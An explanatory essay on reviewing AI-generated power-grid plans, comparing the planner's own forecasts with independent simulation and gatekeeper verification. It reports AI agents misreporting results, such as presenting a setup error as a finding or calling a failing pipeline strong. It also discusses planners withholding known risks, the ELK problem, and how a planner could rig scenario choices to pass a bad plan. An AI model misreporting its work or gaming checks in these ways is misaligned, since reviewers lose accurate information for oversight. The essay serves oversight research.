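# Independent simulation of AI plans versus asking the planner about consequences

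## What are the two ways to check what an AI's plan would do?

An AI's plan usually needs somebody's approval before anyone acts on it. To decide whether to approve it, that person needs some idea of what the plan would cause. They can ask the AI, or they can run the plan in a model of the world that the AI did not build and cannot change. Engineers and military staffs have long used both methods on human plans, so much of the relevant experience is older than current AI.

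The *planner* is the AI system that proposes the plan, and the *reviewer* is the person or body that decides whether the plan may go ahead. A *what-if question* asks what the plan would lead to under a stated condition, such as an equipment failure. A *self-forecast* is the planner's prediction of what its plan would cause. A *simulator* is a model that predicts outcomes from a starting state and some actions, and *independent simulation* means testing the plan in a simulator that the planner neither built nor controls.

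### A power grid in a heat wave

During a week of extreme heat, a city needs 3,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity at the hottest hour. (The city and its figures are fictional; the engineering is standard.) Local power stations supply 1,800 MW, and the other 1,200 MW arrive over three parallel transmission lines called North, East and West. The operator can't choose how the power divides among the lines, because that depends on their electrical properties. These three are electrically alike, so each carries 400 MW. But West is old, and in this heat it can safely carry only 300 MW.

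The planner, a language model working for the grid operator, proposes a switching plan, which is a timed list of equipment to connect and disconnect. Under the plan, West goes out of service from 14:00 to 20:00, North and East carry 600 MW each, well under their limit of 1,000 MW, and a 400 MW gas plant in the city stands ready to start if either line fails. Operators do switch lines off to protect a grid, and language models can already propose such steps. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model trained to choose which further lines to switch off when a utility has shut down part of its network to avoid starting wildfires. The model outputs a structured list of actions that software can verify before anybody carries them out.

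The reviewer, here the engineer in charge of the control room, asks what happens if North fails at 17:00. The question is based on a rule called the N-1 criterion. As UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* defines it, the probable loss of any single line, generator or transformer must not set off a cascade of further failures or cut off a significant amount of consumption. (UCTE was the association of continental Europe's grid operators.) The rule is harder to meet on hot days. On 8 September 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Southwest began an 11-minute disturbance that left about 2.7 million customers without power. FERC and NERC (2012), the US energy regulator and the North American grid-reliability body, did not regard the loss of the line as the sole cause.

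The reviewer can ask the planner what its plan would do and get a reply in seconds. The planner might answer that East would jump to 1,200 MW, which is 20% over its limit, but that the operator's rules tolerate 25% for 15 minutes. The gas plant would reach full output in ten minutes, East would drop back to 800 MW, and no customer would lose power. If the reviewer asks why West can't stay connected, the planner can explain that if North then failed, West would carry 600 MW, twice what it can withstand. Follow-up questions take little time or effort, and the planner gives reasons, which a simulator does not.

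To check by simulation, the reviewer opens the operator's network model, loads the conditions forecast for 17:00, takes out West as the plan requires and North as the question requires, and solves for the flow of power. The program searches for a set of voltages at which the power entering every junction equals the power leaving it, then uses those voltages to calculate the load on each line. The reviewer runs the simulation once for the moment after the failure and once with the gas plant at full output, then compares the results with the limits.

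The line loadings match the planner's prediction of 1,200 MW and then 800 MW. But the output also includes voltages, which the planner had not mentioned and the reviewer had not thought to ask about. In the southern suburbs, the voltage falls to 0.91 of its normal value until the gas plant is running. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on AI agents for power networks, counts anything outside 0.95 to 1.05 as a violation.

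How a competent planner might miss this is easy to see. Engineers often use a shortcut, the DC approximation, in which the flow from junction *i* to junction *j* is

flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The shortcut is fast because it assumes that every voltage has its normal magnitude, so it cannot reveal a low one. In the supervised stage of its training, the wildfire-switching model learned to imitate solutions that an optimiser had computed under DC constraints. A planner with only that schooling could get every line right and overlook the voltages. So could a reviewer whose simulator used the same shortcut.

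Grid operation is one of the few fields that already have the tools for this kind of check. The reliability standard TOP-001-3, as quoted in NERC's guidance, requires each transmission operator to ensure that real-time conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes.

Asking and simulating are harder to tell apart when the planner runs the simulator itself. *GridMind* (2025) describes an AI agent that removes each transmission element in turn, calls a standard power-flow solver, checks that the solution is valid and ranks the elements whose loss would do most damage. Its numbers are calculated from physics, which makes them much better than a language model's unaided guess. But if that agent had also written the plan, it would be choosing the starting conditions, the cases to run and the findings to report. A reviewer who read only its summary would still be relying on the planner's own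 forecast, although a well-researched one. The check is independent only if the reviewer, or someone who answers to the reviewer, sets up the run and reads the output.

### Other kinds of simulator

The operator's network model is a *digital twin*, a simulator of one real system that is continually updated with data from that system. A *world model* is a simulator learned from data, often a neural network, that predicts the next state after an action. Someone could train one on ten years of the city's control-room records. It might learn patterns in demand that no engineer had written into an equation, though those records would include few heat waves like this one.

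A *sandbox* is an isolated copy of a software environment where actions run but have no effect outside it. The plan's switching commands could run there against a copy of the control software. That would expose a mistyped line name but wouldn't show what would happen to voltage. A *wargame* suits plans whose outcome depends on what other people decide. It is a structured exercise in which people or programs play opposing sides and their choices shape events. In a wargame of the heat wave, one team might play the operators of the neighbouring grid, who face the same heat and would rather keep their power.

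### Why not simply ask?

Most reviewers cannot foresee a plan's consequences unaided, so they need a forecast. The planner is the best-informed source available because it has access to the purpose of every step, the data it worked from and the alternatives it rejected. But its own plan is under review, so it may not report honestly. Even if it does, a mistaken belief that led to a bad plan will usually make the forecast wrong too.

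If a planner finds and fixes nine in ten of the dangerous flaws in its drafts, a reviewer who then asks it about flaws can't expect it to find nine in ten of the rest, because it has already missed those once. A pointed question can still help by drawing its attention to a case it neglected. But a second look by the same planner is less reliable than its overall record suggests, and how much less has to be measured.

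The European blackout of 4 November 2006 shows how human operators can misjudge the consequences of their own plans. The German operator E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off a double-circuit line so that a new cruise ship could pass down the river Ems to the sea. UCTE found that at about 21:30, E.ON Netz staff wrongly assumed, without any numerical computation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion afterwards. Load built up on another line, connecting E.ON Netz to its neighbour RWE, and at 22:08 RWE telephoned to ask for urgent action. The dispatchers decided to join two sections of a substation, expecting the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes, but UCTE's later simulations showed that this raised it by 67 amperes. The line tripped at once, the failures spread, and the European grid broke into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

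UCTE declined to call that last step a cause of the blackout, because the grid was already insecure and the dispatchers were acting in a rush. The earlier judgement matters more, because there had been time to check it by computation. UCTE's simulations of the network just after the switching showed that losing either of two other lines would have tripped the overloaded line immediately. The people who wanted to carry out the operation also forecast its effects, and they relied on experience.

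Independent simulation also had limits that night. At 21:30, RWE correctly calculated that its own grid was heavily loaded but secure. Its analysis left out failures inside E.ON Netz's territory. A warning helps only if it changes what operators do. According to FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012), one utility's contingency model had shown 44 minutes before the 2011 line failure that losing one of two transformers would overload the other, but the blackout still happened.

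### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version of asking the planner in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the word "genie" for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and he suggested that it might show its user the likely outcome and ask for confirmation before acting. He thought it prudent on balance to use such a preview if one were available. He also imagined people building a separate question-answering AI solely to predict what a more powerful one would do, so that the forecast would not come from the planner.

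*Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on the book, describes a problem with the preview. The AI must summarise, because the future is too large to describe fully in a conversation. If it has misunderstood what people value, and does not know where, it has no reason to mention the detail they would object to. Independent simulation solves only part of this problem. In the grid example, the low voltage stood out because engineers had written down a limit beforehand. A simulation of an economic policy might produce ten thousand numbers without any such limits, and somebody would still have to decide which to look at.

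Eric Drexler's 2023 proposal for "open agencies" has one main principle, which is to separate the roles of planning, judging and acting. Some AI models generate many competing plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps while monitors watch the results. Drexler offered this as an alternative to a single opaque agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher davidad, applies the same label to the Safeguarded AI programme, a gatekeeper design that checks an AI's output against a model before the output takes effect.

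Drexler's scheme divides roles, but he notes that one very capable model could in principle fill several of them. If copies of a single model write the plan and criticise it, both would share any blind spot about voltage. The operator's network model does not inherit the planner's blind spots in that way, though it has its own.

### Testing a plan and testing the AI that carries it out

So far the plan has been a list. Someone wrote it down, the reviewer can read it, and whoever carries it out does what it contains. A simulator can test such a *fixed plan* without the planner being present. In symbols, the simulator computes

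sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

where s is the state of the grid, a is the action on the list for time t, and w stands for outside events such as weather and failures. Each what-if question is a choice of w. A plan may contain branches ("if North fails, start the gas plant") and still be fixed in this sense, provided that the branches are on paper.

An *adaptive agent*, by contrast, chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far, including the results of its earlier actions. GridDebugAgent, a system in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, works like this on a simulated network. It reads the network's state, tries a correction such as adjusting a generator, recalculates the power flow and checks for remaining violations, repeating these steps for at most 50 rounds. There is no complete list of its actions for a reviewer to inspect beforehand.

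Suppose North fails at 17:00 and the gas plant does not start. The fixed plan has no entry for this, so the control room takes over. An adaptive agent would keep acting. It might reconnect West and risk burning it out, or black out one suburb to save the others, and the reviewer couldn't tell which from a successful test of the fixed plan. To find out, the reviewer has to run the agent itself in the simulator through a series of simulated emergencies, repeating each one several times if the agent's choices vary from run to run. To answer a what-if question, the agent now has to predict its own later decisions as well as the grid's behavior.

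Fixed plans also have a weakness, because a test covers only the conditions it assumed. E.ON Netz and its neighbours had properly studied switching off the line over the Ems at 01:00 on 5 November, with reduced power transfers to the Netherlands. Then the shipyard asked to do it three hours earlier, at 22:00 on 4 November. The market rules no longer allowed the same reduction, and the neighbours did not hear of the new time until 19:00 that evening. The earlier result no longer applied because the grid conditions had changed.

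Drexler's bounded steps suggest a compromise in which the AI adapts only by issuing a series of short fixed plans, each checked separately. This would work for much of a heat wave, since demand changes over hours and a power-flow run is quick. It would not work just after a line fails. In 2006 the overloaded line tripped immediately after the dispatchers' last switching step, and the cascade left no time to review a new plan. If an AI is to respond that quickly, the reviewer has to approve its way of responding in advance.

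## How far can a planner's own predictions be trusted?

In the heat-wave example, the planner's reply left out the low voltage in the southern suburbs. Perhaps it didn't know about the problem, because it had learned from calculations that treat every voltage as normal. Perhaps it had estimated the voltages wrongly while drafting the plan and repeated the error when the reviewer asked. Or perhaps it knew the voltage would fall and didn't say so. The reviewer reads the same reassuring reply in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. Ignorance does limited harm if the planner admits it is unsure. Catching a repeated error requires a check that doesn't rely on the planner's own reasoning. Giving the planner more knowledge won't fix silence about something it already knows, because that is a fault in how its developers trained it to answer questions.

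### Does a planner know when it is likely to fail?

Researchers test a planner's predictions by asking an AI agent how likely it is to succeed at a task and then counting its successes. A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the plans it rates at 80% work. It also discriminates well, meaning that it gives higher ratings to the plans that work than to those that fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested a range of models and found that every one was overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance.

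*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with their results on 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent wrote a patch, and a fresh run of the same model read the patch and the surrounding code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. On average, GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance that its patches were correct, but 35% of them worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and 22% worked, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and 27% worked.

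Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct on average. A reviewer who knows that a forecast of 73% has meant a success rate of 35% in the past can lower the forecast, and when Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT forecasts statistically, the calibration error almost vanished. The bigger problem was discrimination, the ability to tell successful patches from failed ones. Given one of each, picked at random, a useless forecaster rates the successful patch higher half the time. The three models did so 58%, 51% and 55% of the time, though with only 100 tasks the margins of error are wide. From such a model's corrected forecast, a reviewer can learn that about a third of similar patches work, but almost nothing about whether this particular patch will.

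A planner's forecasts also don't reliably improve as it works. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they moved through multi-step tasks. In the programming tests, confidence usually fell during the work, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. All these models are older than today's best, but Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not generally better at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, except within the Claude family. General progress may therefore not solve the problem.

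Training can help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model act in text-based environments, state its confidence at every step, and receive a reward that depended on the final result. If *c* is the stated probability of success, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the calibration part of the reward is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose that the true chance of success is *p*. The average reward is then

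1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the agent reports, and it is smallest when *c* equals *p*. The agent therefore earns the most reward by reporting its honest estimate. After training on live household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

Hathidara then found that the agent had learned to recognise from its first step which *tasks* it would fail, but was much worse at telling a successful *attempt* from a failing one at the same task. The reviewer in the control room needs the second ability, because they have one plan to judge. An experienced engineer already knows that heat-wave plans often go wrong. The method also needs many attempts with known results. A game provides these easily, but a grid operator sees few heat waves and never learns how a rejected plan would have turned out.

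### Can a planner find the faults in its own plan?

In the best-known experiment on this, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*) tested GPT-4 on 100 block-stacking problems, in which it had to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. GPT-4 solved 40 with a single attempt. It solved 55 when it also criticised and rewrote each plan until it approved of the result or reached a limit of 15 rounds. When a program called VAL did the checking instead, GPT-4 solved 88.

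VAL checks that the rules permit each action in the current arrangement, updates the arrangement after each one, and compares the final arrangement with the goal. It is therefore an exact simulator of a very small world. No model of a power grid is exact, so the 88 shows what outside checking can do under ideal conditions.

GPT-4's critique helped so little because it approved faulty plans. It approved 92 of the 100 final plans, and 38 of those were wrong. Of all the final plans, 55% were valid, compared with 59% of those GPT-4 approved. Valmeekam and colleagues note that some of the gain from 40 to 55 valid plans may have come from the extra attempts.

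The repeated rewriting explains part of this. GPT-4 wrote another plan whenever it detected a fault, so most of the faulty plans that reached the end had faults it could not detect. On a separate set of 500 plans, the same group found that GPT-4 approved only 64 of the 345 faulty ones. A reviewer usually receives plans that have already been filtered by the planner, because a capable planner checks its draft before handing it in.

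That second set of plans comes from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), which extended the experiment to other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is block stacking with the familiar words disguised. Each figure is the number of problems solved out of 100.

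| Puzzle | One attempt | Own critique | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 |
| Block stacking | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Outside block stacking, self-critique made the results worse, largely because GPT-4 made the opposite error and rejected correct answers. In separate tests, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as ordinary block stacking, so GPT-4's judgement must have depended on familiar wording. The external checker didn't have this problem, but it couldn't supply good plans, and the score stayed at 8.

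Detailed feedback mattered less than a reliable check of whether an answer was correct. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 each block-stacking question up to 25 times, without giving it any feedback, and let the checker pick out any correct answer. GPT-4 solved 72 problems this way.

These earlier scores don't show that self-checking must fail, because developers have since learned to train models to check their own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after such training, even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately and get better at judging other models' solutions.

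A narrower weakness persisted in models after GPT-4. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle errors from outside. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could catch in someone else's. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. Forcing the model to continue with a word that signals a correction, such as "wait", removed most of the gap. The models could already correct these errors, but something about reading their own text kept them from doing so. A reviewer might therefore do better to paste the plan into a new session, without saying who wrote it, than to ask in the conversation that produced it.

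Longer projects give an agent more chances to go wrong, because it must first decide whether to check its work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) separates that decision from whether the check catches an error and whether the agent then repairs it. The experiment required GPT-4 to check every time, and its verdicts were poor. One agent described in *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of real AI research tasks, barely checked. It predicted that returns, the score in its task, "should improve substantially", and they came out near zero. Later it described its pipeline as strong when the average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method it was trying to beat. It made each prediction after changing the code or launching a job, without testing either. When results were poor, agents blamed the settings or the training time and did not change their approach.

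Much stronger models make subtler versions of this mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own daily work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who asked it about the experiment would have been given its own set-up error as a finding.

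In a later round that included the newest models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Some models also favour their own work, which matters if a reviewer asks a planner whether its plan is better than another's. In the programming tests, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about all the models' patches.

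The wording of the question makes some difference. When Kaddour and colleagues told the forecasting run to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. One failed patch was supposed to make an identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer run judged the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting run traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier anyway, and gave it 25%. For GPT, however, the new instruction lowered the ratings of good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it made GPT more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their ratings more for bad patches, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

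### What if the planner knows and doesn't say?

Hathidara's agent got its reward from what happened in the game. Many questions about a plan can't be scored that way because nobody ever observes the true answer, so somebody has to grade the planner's replies instead, and graders can be fooled.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examines this question using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which forecasts what the cameras will show if the AI takes a proposed sequence of actions. To predict well, it has to keep track of what happens in the vault. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor represents the theft internally, since the theft is how the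 photograph got there. But the predicted video appears to show the diamond in place, so people who watch it can't tell that the diamond was stolen.

The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor what it has predicted, so the developers add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on scenarios in which people are sure of the answer, and reward it for giving that answer.

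At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. One, which the report calls the direct translator, puts into words what the predictor has represented about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree in every scenario that people understand, so the training rewards them equally. They differ when the video misleads people, and the developers have no correct answers for those scenarios.

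Training may even favour the human simulator, because when graders make mistakes, it gets rewarded for repeating them and the direct translator loses reward for answering correctly. The human simulator might also be easier to learn. A very capable predictor may represent the world in terms very different from ours, and translating from those terms could be harder than modelling a person who watches a screen.

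On the grid, the control-room display corresponds to the screen. Suppose a voltage sensor is stuck at a normal reading, and the planner can detect the fault from neighbouring readings. If its developers rewarded answers that agreed with the display, the planner has learned to report normal voltage anyway, even without any intent to deceive.

The report covers many possible fixes, including better-equipped graders and penalties for reporters that are complicated or slow. For each one, Christiano and colleagues describe a way training could still produce a human simulator. They were looking for a fix that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any that had a conceivable failure. Their argument therefore shows that grading answers doesn't guarantee honest ones, but not how often real training goes wrong in this way.

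Later researchers tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity instead of its answers. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched that activity for a pattern that, like truth, gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. On a set of question-answering tests, their method did slightly better than asking the models directly. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many patterns with no connection to truth satisfy the same condition. They also showed that the search could settle on the opinion of a character mentioned in the text, which is close to what the human simulator does.

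Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success in 2023 with models that they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They fitted a simple classifier, or probe, to the models' internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. So the correct answer can be readable inside a model even when the model gives a wrong one. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew every right answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) deals with errors that models were not directed to make, and that show up in probes but not in a model's stated confidence. A probe for "the southern suburbs will have low voltage" would need examples in which engineers already knew the voltage, and its accuracy would be least certain in the unfamiliar conditions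 where the reviewer most wants it.

### Human planners have the same trouble

People also forecast their own plans badly, and psychologists call one form of this the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The average prediction was 34 days, and the average thesis took more than 55. The students also underestimated the time when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, predicting just under 49 days on average.

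Further experiments traced the students' optimism to how little they used past experience. When they thought aloud, they mostly described how the work would unfold and rarely mentioned how long earlier assignments had taken. If they did recall past delays, they blamed one-off causes, much as the research agents blamed their settings. Outside observers made more use of the past record and, if anything, overestimated how long other people would take. The optimism disappeared when the experimenters had students connect their earlier experience with the new prediction.

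The students gained nothing by misleading the researchers, but promoters of public works stand to gain from a low cost estimate because it helps to get a project approved. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, and two colleagues examined 258 transport projects. They found that nine in ten had cost more than forecast and that the average overrun was 28%. A 2005 study by the same group found that rail projects carried, on average, about half the passengers forecast. Forecasts of road traffic were often wrong too, but the errors were much less one-sided.

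Flyvbjerg concluded that error alone could not explain the cost figures and that promoters had deliberately misled the public. He inferred this from the pattern of errors, but honest optimism would also lower cost forecasts and raise passenger forecasts, and projects with overly optimistic forecasts are the ones that win approval. The distinction matters less to a reviewer than to a historian, because the same remedy works against both deception and optimism. The reviewer can start from how similar projects turned out and require the promoter to justify any departure from that record.

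A reviewer can treat an AI planner the same way by keeping a record of its forecasts and the results. This is easier with an AI than with a person, because the same model can produce hundreds of forecasts in a week. Developers give a planner the promoter's incentive if they reward it for getting its plans approved by reviewers and not for how the plans turn out.

### What asking is good for

All this evidence counts against taking a planner's verdict on its own plan at face value, but reviewers can also ask for other information, such as the biggest risk. In one programming task, the run that examined the problem before any patch existed gave a 45% chance of success and named the biggest risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. The run that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. The named risk would have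 been useful even if the reviewer had ignored both percentages, because an engineer could have looked up the setting.

Besides giving reasons for its choices, the planner can fill gaps in the plan. If the reviewer asks what should happen when the gas plant fails to start, the planner can propose a fallback, such as reconnecting West for ten minutes while crews prepare to cut demand. A network model can test that fallback once somebody has written it down, but it can't propose one.

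Some causes of failure lie outside the simulator. Suppose the crew that has to open one of West's switches by hand is also on call for a hospital on the hottest day of the year. The power-flow equations don't include crews, but a planner that has read the staff roster might mention the conflict if a reviewer asks, "Who has to do what, and by when?" The reviewer can then call the depot to check. Most of the planner's answers to such questions are details like this, such as a rule it relied on, a delivery time it assumed, or a person it expects to be available. Someone else can check each of these without trusting the planner's judgement of the whole plan.

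Asking the planner is also cheap. In the programming tests, an ordinary review cost about 23 cents per patch, and a bug-hunting review cost 52 cents. A grid operator already has a network model, but a hospital or a city government may have no simulator to test a plan, and building one could take months. For many everyday plans, people will pay for no check beyond a few pointed questions to the planner.

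## How does an independent simulation test a plan?

A grid operator can run its network model in minutes, but deciding what to run takes most of the work. If the planner makes those decisions, it can get a good result for a bad plan without changing the software.

### From plan to verdict

The plan arrives as text, but a simulator needs commands. "Take West out of service at 14:00" becomes a breaker to open at each end of the line, in a set order. "A gas plant stands ready" needs numbers, such as how long the plant takes to start and how often it fails to start. The reviewer has to decide what each vague phrase means. The planner can draft the commands, since that saves time and an engineer can read them. But it shouldn't choose the plant's start-up time, which the reviewer can take from the plant's test records. The control room should later carry out the same file that was simulated. If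 anyone edits it after the test, even to change one breaker, the test has to be rerun.

Next, the reviewer sets the starting state: the demand in each district, the output of each power station, the lines under repair and the temperature, which affects how much each line can carry. These figures should come from the operator's measurements and forecasts. If the planner supplied them and put demand at 2,900 MW instead of 3,000, East would appear to carry 100 MW less after North failed. The reviewer also decides how old the data may be, since moving the Ems switching by three hours was enough to make E.ON Netz's study of it out of date. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) notes that collecting such data can be the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

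Then the reviewer chooses the scenarios. The N-1 criterion makes some of them compulsory for every plan. A network with 200 lines, generators and transformers in total needs 200 runs, which is easy. But there are 19,900 possible pairs of failures and 1,313,400 possible triples, and demand and weather vary as well. So the reviewer samples the other cases at random, after deciding how likely each event is and which events tend to happen together. The planner may suggest extra cases, and some will be useful because it can identify what its plan depends on. But it shouldn't be able to remove a case, set the probabilities or see the random draws before it submits the plan.

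In each run, the model simulates the afternoon from 14:00 to 20:00, applying the plan's commands and the scenario's events and recalculating the flows. The reviewer fixes the model's version and settings beforehand, including whether it solves the full equations or uses the DC approximation. Sometimes the program can't find any set of voltages that balances the network. The cause may be a numerical glitch, or there may be no such voltages, in which case the real grid would collapse. The safe rule is to count these runs as failures until an engineer has explained them, because a planner that could discard them as faulty might be discarding runs in which the real grid would black out.

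The reviewer also decides what to measure. If the planner had chosen the measurements in the heat-wave example, it might have reported the line loads and left out the voltages. Running the same scenarios without the plan also helps, because doing nothing can be dangerous too. In the example, leaving West connected would overload it. A plan that fails in 2% of scenarios may be worth carrying out if the grid would otherwise fail in 20%.

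Finally, the reviewer applies a pass rule written before the first run. It might require that no customer loses power after any single failure, that every voltage stays within 5% of normal, and that none of 300 random runs ends in a blackout. The heat-wave plan fails because of the low voltage in the southern suburbs. Ten minutes of low voltage may do little harm. If so, the reviewer can adopt a wider limit for short periods, give the reasons, and apply it to later plans too. But if the reviewer relaxes the limit whenever a plan breaks it, no plan can fail the test.

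### What each kind of simulator can represent

The procedure is much the same for any simulator, but the questions it can answer depend on what the simulator contains.

| Simulator | What it represents well | Use in the heat-wave plan | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model | Quantities that follow known equations, even in new conditions | Line loads and voltages after North fails | Crews, customers and software faults |
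| Digital twin | One real system in its present state | This afternoon's grid, with current repairs | Anything without a sensor or a record |
| Sandbox | Software running as it would in live use | Whether each command reaches the right breaker | Physical effects |
| Agent-based model | Many people or firms reacting to events and to each other | How households respond to a request to save power | What one particular person will do |
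| Learned world model | Patterns in past data that nobody has written down as rules | Demand during a hot week | Conditions that are rare in the data |

These kinds overlap. The operator's digital twin, for instance, contains a physics model. A twin can also keep checking a plan after approval. CSIRO's *RAI Digital Twin*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends simulating an AI system before it starts work and again during operation, so that a warning can arrive before a harmful decision takes effect. In the control room, a twin could repeat the test at 16:30 with the actual demand.

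An agent-based model gives each simulated person or firm rules for responding to events, then adds up what they do. Suppose the operator asks 100,000 households to turn down their air conditioning, and each has a 30% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the share that agrees will almost always be within half a percentage point of 30%. If they all watch the same news report about the electricity company's profits, the share could be far lower. The modeller has to decide how much people influence one another, and usually has less evidence for that than for the reactance of a power line.

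A reviewer can also connect simulators. The household model could forecast demand, and the physics model could use that forecast to calculate the voltages. Any error in the forecast would carry over into the voltages.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a revised plan passes every compulsory case and then gets through 300 random scenarios without a blackout. If its true failure rate is *p*, and each scenario is an independent draw, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

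(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. A plan with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through all 300 runs less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three: after *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. If one of the 300 runs had ended in a blackout, the bound would be about 1.6%.

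This figure bounds the failure rate inside the simulator, for scenarios drawn the way the reviewer chose. It doesn't cover anything the simulator leaves out. If the reviewer had used the DC approximation, the plan could have completed 3 million runs without showing a low voltage.

The choice of probabilities matters just as much. Suppose the reviewer gives North a 4% chance of failing that afternoon and the gas plant a 4% chance of not starting, and treats the two as independent. Both would then happen in one run in 625, and there is a 62% chance that 300 runs would include no such case. But heat may strain both at once, and on real afternoons like this one they might fail together one time in 50. With West out as well, East would be overloaded for longer than the rules allow, and the city could lose power. The real failure rate would then be at least 2%, twice the bound, even though the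 reviewer calculated the bound correctly.

The calculation also assumes that the planner gets one attempt. A plan with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs by luck. If the planner submits 20 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or about 63%. The reviewer should therefore count the attempts and ask for more runs per plan as the number of attempts grows. With 20 attempts, about 600 clean runs per plan would bring the overall chance of a lucky pass back to 5%. Each attempt also needs new scenarios, because a planner that has seen the old ones can fit its next plan to them.

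### The gatekeeper

However many simulations the reviewer runs, some cases remain untested. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, makes a similar criticism of the usual safety tests for AI models. A set of test questions can reveal a danger, but finding none gives little confidence about questions outside the set. He wrote the paper as the founding thesis of a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He wanted a guarantee that would hold for every plausible starting condition, even if there were infinitely many.

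He proposed a *gatekeeper*, a checkpoint between a powerful AI and the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes the general design. The design includes a world model, which here means any mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings, including equations written by hand. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. If it can't, the output doesn't take effect.

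A small part of the heat-wave plan shows how a proof differs from a sample. When West is out and North has failed, East carries all the power that the city imports. Ignoring losses, that is the demand minus the 1,800 MW that local stations supply. Suppose engineers can guarantee that demand at 17:00 will be between 2,950 and 3,040 MW. Then

load on East ≤ 3,040 − 1,800 = 1,240 MW

East is allowed to carry up to 1,250 MW for 15 minutes, so this part of the plan is safe for every demand in the range. Sampled runs could not prove this, however many there were. If the engineers could guarantee only that demand would stay below 3,080 MW, the load might reach 1,280 MW, and the gatekeeper would have to reject the plan even if demand was very likely to be lower.

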